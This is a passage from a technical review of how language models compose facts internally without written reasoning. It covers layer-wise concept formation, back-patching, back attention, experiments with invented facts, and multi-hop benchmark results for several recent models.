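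The edit used only English words but changed the answer in Chinese, so the two languages must share part of the representation that leads to the answer. The shared part may be a language-neutral concept of bigness that overlaps with the direction for "big", rather than anything specific to English. Repeating the edit with the French or Spanish words would help to distinguish these explanations. If those edits worked equally well, English would be only a convenient source of labels.

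### Concepts that form more than once

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, found that the process is often less tidy than the one a three-band profile suggests, in which each concept forms once and then gives way to a word. The figures here come from the corrected version of August 2026, which withdrew some of the claims in the original May version.

Henry examined seven concepts in 35 models: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each concept, he compared texts that express it with texts that don't. At layer ℓ, he measured the separation between the two groups of hidden states:

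S(ℓ) = |mean(A) − mean(B)| / √[½(tr Σ(A) + tr Σ(B))]

The numerator is the distance between the groups' averages. The denominator contains tr Σ, the total variance within a group, so the measure is high when the groups are far apart relative to their spread.

Henry found an average of 2.20 regions per concept and model, each built around a peak in S. If each concept formed only once, S would have a single peak. For example, in the 24-layer model Pythia 1.4B, temporal order had peaks at layers 4 and 12, or 17% and 50% of the way through by his numbering. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation by 46.5% in the shallow region and 77.5% in the deep one.

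Some regions peaked in the first one or two layers, especially for concepts with strong verbal cues, such as credibility. Henry suggests that these early peaks reflect the words themselves more than deep computation, although a direct comparison with the token vectors did not confirm this. The peaks are consistent with the caveat that the J-lens may miss content in early layers.

However, the number of regions depends on the method. Henry's procedure divides the whole network into regions, so every layer belongs to one by construction. It also counts peaks as small as 0.5% of the highest separation, and a stricter threshold would give fewer peaks. The finding that many curves have several peaks is more important than the finding that concepts occupy every layer.

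Several peaks are compatible with staging. Canada could become available at the word "Oshawa" in a shallow layer and again at the last position in a deeper layer, after attention has moved it there. The sequential account requires only that the copy the model uses come before the answer, so the layer where a concept first appears may be the wrong one to compare with the answer. Henry's concepts are also broad properties of a text, and we don't yet know whether concepts of countries and people form in several regions too.

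### Do longer computations use more depth?

The layers' general roles also limit the depth available for a chain of lookups. If consecutive hops were always about 17% of the network's depth apart, the median gap in Sonnet 4.5's two-hop swaps, a four-hop question would need three such gaps, or 51% of the network. That would nearly fill the band from 38% to 92% of depth, and a fifth hop would not fit. The spacing is not fixed, however, since the steps in Opus 4.5's arithmetic were closer together.

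Csordás, Manning and Potts found no sign that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models use more depth on longer chains. Shao and colleagues nevertheless predict that harder tasks leave fewer layers idle, partly because earlier work suggests that complex problems need more layers than simple ones.

The two views may concern different kinds of difficulty. A question can be hard because its wording is complex or its facts are rare, without requiring more hops. A model could also fit in extra hops by both starting earlier and finishing later, which an average depth would not show.

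## Questions models fail although they know both facts

A model may correctly complete both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" but still fail on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". On the sequential account, the model may identify John Lennon too late for the remaining layers to retrieve his wife's name. Giving it more layers after that point should then fix the error. Extra layers would be unlikely to help if the model had only a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono.

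### Running layers a second time

Biran and colleagues tested this on 202 to 595 such failures per model. In four of the six models, the intermediate concept became readable later on average in the failures than in the successes. To give the models more time, they used a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the model on the failed query and record the hidden state at one position and layer, such as layer 15 at the word "Imagine".
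2. Run the same query again and insert the recorded state at the same position in a shallower layer, such as layer 5.
3. Let the model continue from there and generate an answer.
4. Try other pairs of layers, and count the query as corrected if any pair produces the right answer.

In this example, layers 6 to 15 process the state twice, so the model gets ten extra layers of computation with no new weights or training.

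| Model (number of layers) | Corrected by patching the end of the first hop | Corrected by patching the last position |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 63% | 62% |

These figures show how many failures back-patching could correct with the best pair of layers for each query, chosen after checking the answers. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, about 39% of failures would count as corrected. Neighbouring pairs tend to give similar results, so luck probably contributes less than that, but the table doesn't show how much. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not practical for running a model. They also report that it kept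 100% of the correctly answered queries correct, but under the same rule this means only that at least one pair kept the answer correct for each query.

Two controls would help rule out luck. One is to choose a single pair of layers using half of the failures and test it on the other half. The other is to count how often back-patching produces a particular wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wife of a different musician. If Yoko Ono came up no more often than that wrong answer, back-patching would only be making the model name some musician's wife.

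The layers where back-patching worked are consistent with the depth explanation. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the last position worked best when they moved a deep state into a shallow layer, which left most of the network's layers to finish the computation. But in a third or more of the failures, the right answer was already readable at that position. In those cases, the second pass may have strengthened an answer the model had almost reached, without any new lookup.

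### Letting shallow layers read deeper ones

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studied a harder word order, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is" (answer: Leopold). In the question about "Imagine", the model reads both relations before the song. Here both relations follow Mozart's name, and the model reads "mother" before "spouse", so the second lookup has to happen at a later position.

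Llama 2 7B scored three candidate answers to each of 568 questions of this kind, in which every item was a person. The right answer scored highest in 52.3% of cases, the intermediate concept (in the Mozart example, his mother, Maria) in 42.4%, and the equivalent of Mozart's own wife in 5.3%. In almost nine out of ten errors, then, the model had found the intermediate concept but not the final answer.

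Their tracing suggests why the model failed. In these cases, the last position drew heavily on what the model had stored at the word "mother" around layer 28 of 32. The remaining layers could still use this to raise Leopold's score a little, but it raised Maria's more. Yu and colleagues say this partly agrees with the idea that the first hop finishes too late, but they add that a late intermediate concept also competes with the answer.

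Their remedy, back attention, lets a shallow layer attend to deeper hidden states from a first pass through the network. If hₛ stands for the shallow layer's hidden states and hₜ for the deeper ones, it computes

B = softmax((hₛ W_Q)(hₜ W_K)ᵀ / √d) hₜ W_V W_O

where the W matrices are learned and d is the size of the vectors being compared. Ordinary attention has the same form but takes both sets of states from the same layer. The model adds B to the shallow layer's states and runs again. Unlike back-patching, this doesn't require anyone to know the answer, because the model learns which states to retrieve. In the Mozart example, it learned to bring the states from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" back to layer 6 at the last position.

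With back attention at layer 6, accuracy on two-hop questions rose sharply in five models:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.9% | 34.6% |

However, the "before" models had no training on the task, so some of the gain may come from training rather than from access to deeper layers. A fair comparison would train the same number of new weights in a version that can read only its own layer.

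A small arithmetic experiment is more informative because all its models had the same training data. On sums of two or three numbers, a one-layer transformer scored 83.8%, a two-layer transformer 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%. Back attention, which lets the model reuse its own result, improved the score about as much as adding a second layer did.

### Facts the model has only just learned

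Tests that use real facts cannot fully rule out that a model answers through a shortcut instead of combining the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans ruled this out by fine-tuning models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. Training also included complete two-hop questions about 450 other couples, so that the models could learn to combine such facts.

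Without written reasoning, the results depended on where the two facts came from:

| Source of the two facts | Models | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | Chance level |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Llama 3 8B | Above chance |
| Both invented, given in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Above chance |
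| First invented, second real | Llama 3 8B | About 20% |

The models in the first row knew the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. The second row is weak evidence of composition, because a document that contains both facts can teach the model to link Russ directly to Showing.

The last row is much stronger. After training on "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", the model could sometimes name the creator of her favorite language. No training document could have linked an invented person to Scala's creator, so the model must have used Scala as an intermediate step. It answered 20% of the questions, but it already knew only about 65% of the real second facts, so it got roughly three in ten of those it had a chance of answering.

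Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the facts in the first row were stored in the wrong order. They trained layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, and then all layers on two-hop questions. Accuracy stayed at chance. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers and order were the only problem, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy should have been around 50%.

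They suggest instead that the model represents Hay in two incompatible ways. It learns to build a state that makes it output "Hay" when it learns whom Russ married, but it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. Nothing in this training forces the two representations to match. Writing out the steps avoids the problem because the output "Hay" becomes an input.

Zhang and colleagues repaired such a mismatch in small transformers by training the upper layers on facts expressed as hidden states. Balesni and colleagues stored the facts at the right depth but taught them as ordinary text, which did not work. Storing a fact deep enough therefore seems to help only if the model can also look it up from an inferred concept.

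The mismatch alone does not explain the success with Scala, which is also an output of one fact and an input to another. Balesni and colleagues call that result surprising. The model may have already learned from ordinary text to use facts about Scala when the context only implied it. If so, it should fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented, a combination their mixed tests did not include.

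### Removing shortcuts from test questions

Tests on real facts can make models look better at composition than they are. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United States" without using the year 1984, either because her name often appears near those words or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

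*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (late 2024) addressed this problem by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. This is stricter than testing shortened prompts, as Biran and colleagues did. The paper is by the five researchers who had run the first large logit-lens test on LLaMA-2.

On these stricter questions, the best models of the time composed facts in about 80% of cases when the intermediate concept was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. An overall score therefore depends as much on the mix of questions as on the model, and a test made up mostly of country questions would make the problem look nearly solved.

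### How often current models still fail

The hardest of those cases have since become easier. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", many of which have a number as an intermediate answer. The models had to answer immediately. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

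| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Missing knowledge explains few of the errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the score.

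The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini were also helped by filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, added to the end of the prompt. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%.

Open models show a similar pattern on more ordinary facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, using only questions for which the model knew every fact. The models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. If each further hop succeeded as often as the second, a model that answered 64% of two-hop questions would answer about 26% of four-hop questions, so accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate per hop would predict.

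Detkov and colleagues excluded chains in which Wikidata directly linked two items that weren't neighbours. In the remaining chains, items that aren't neighbours can still appear together in training text, so shortcuts may have raised these scores.

When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that smaller models, with 8 billion parameters and trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about three people's birth years, even with all the facts in the prompt. Models seem to learn to combine facts from a prompt only late in training or at a larger scale.

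The longest chains so far come from a small, informal test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. Neither model used reasoning tokens. Four of the prompts ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each of these four prompts identifies the city less directly than the one before.

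| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the exact percentages matter less than the steady fall as the chain gets longer. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

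Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once, and suspects that the looping explains the gain. A second pass would let the model look up facts stored in shallow layers after it has found the intermediate concept, much as back-patching does. But the two models also differ in other ways, and according to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model, not to the loops.

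The best models therefore no longer score as low as GPT-4's generation did. They answer many two-hop questions and some much longer ones. Broader tests show the same trend. Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how long people need for the questions that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. That time has doubled about once a year since 2019, to around three minutes for GPT-5.5. But models still often fail questions when they know the facts involved, and most models usually fail once a question takes four hops.

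### Which explanation fits best?

Four explanations could account for these failures. The model may have too few layers left after the first lookup, its deeper layers may lack the second fact, it may represent the intermediate concept in a form that the second lookup can't use, or it may recall the facts too weakly.

A shortage of layers can't fully explain these failures. The gap between countries and years appeared within the same models, so the number of layers was the same for both. A shortage would explain the gap only if the models needed many more layers to work out a year than a country, and nobody has shown that they do. Filler numbers also almost doubled Gemini's score on three-hop questions. Filler gives the model more positions, but a chain of dependent steps still can't be longer than the number of layers, so many of Gemini's failures on these questions were not due to an absolute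 limit on depth. The extra positions may instead help the model finish the early steps sooner or give it several attempts at the same lookup.

Some evidence suggests that models fail these questions because they recall the facts weakly. In the models that Liu and colleagues studied, facts late in the chain were harder to read from the hidden states when the model failed. When Greenblatt limited the two-hop questions to better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, though Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

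But models can recall two facts at once far more easily than they can chain them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 85.7% of questions that asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death. On two-hop questions, it scored lower than Opus 4, which got 31%. The two sets of questions aren't matched, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the main difficulty is using one result to find the next. The Mozart errors also suggest this, since the model usually recalled the intermediate concept too strongly.

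That leaves missing facts and mismatched representations, which together fit the widest range of results. They explain why models handle facts in the prompt much better, since every layer can read the prompt. They also explain why models fail to combine invented facts learned separately, and they could explain the gap between countries and years if text gives models more practice at looking things up from an implied country than from an implied year. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a large model, because it fails the same way whether a layer lacks a fact or stores it but can't retrieve it from an inferred concept. The failed attempt to force facts into the right layers is evidence for mismatched representations over missing facts, at least when the facts are newly learned.

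Better performance from looped models would not show what a model lacks, because repeating layers could help in all four cases. It adds depth, gives the model another chance to recall a fact, makes facts stored in early layers available again, and encourages the model to represent an inferred concept in the same way as a word it has read. Zhang and colleagues' repair changed only what the upper layers had learned, without adding depth. A similar experiment on a large model, using real facts that it knows but can't chain, would show much more clearly what that model lacks.
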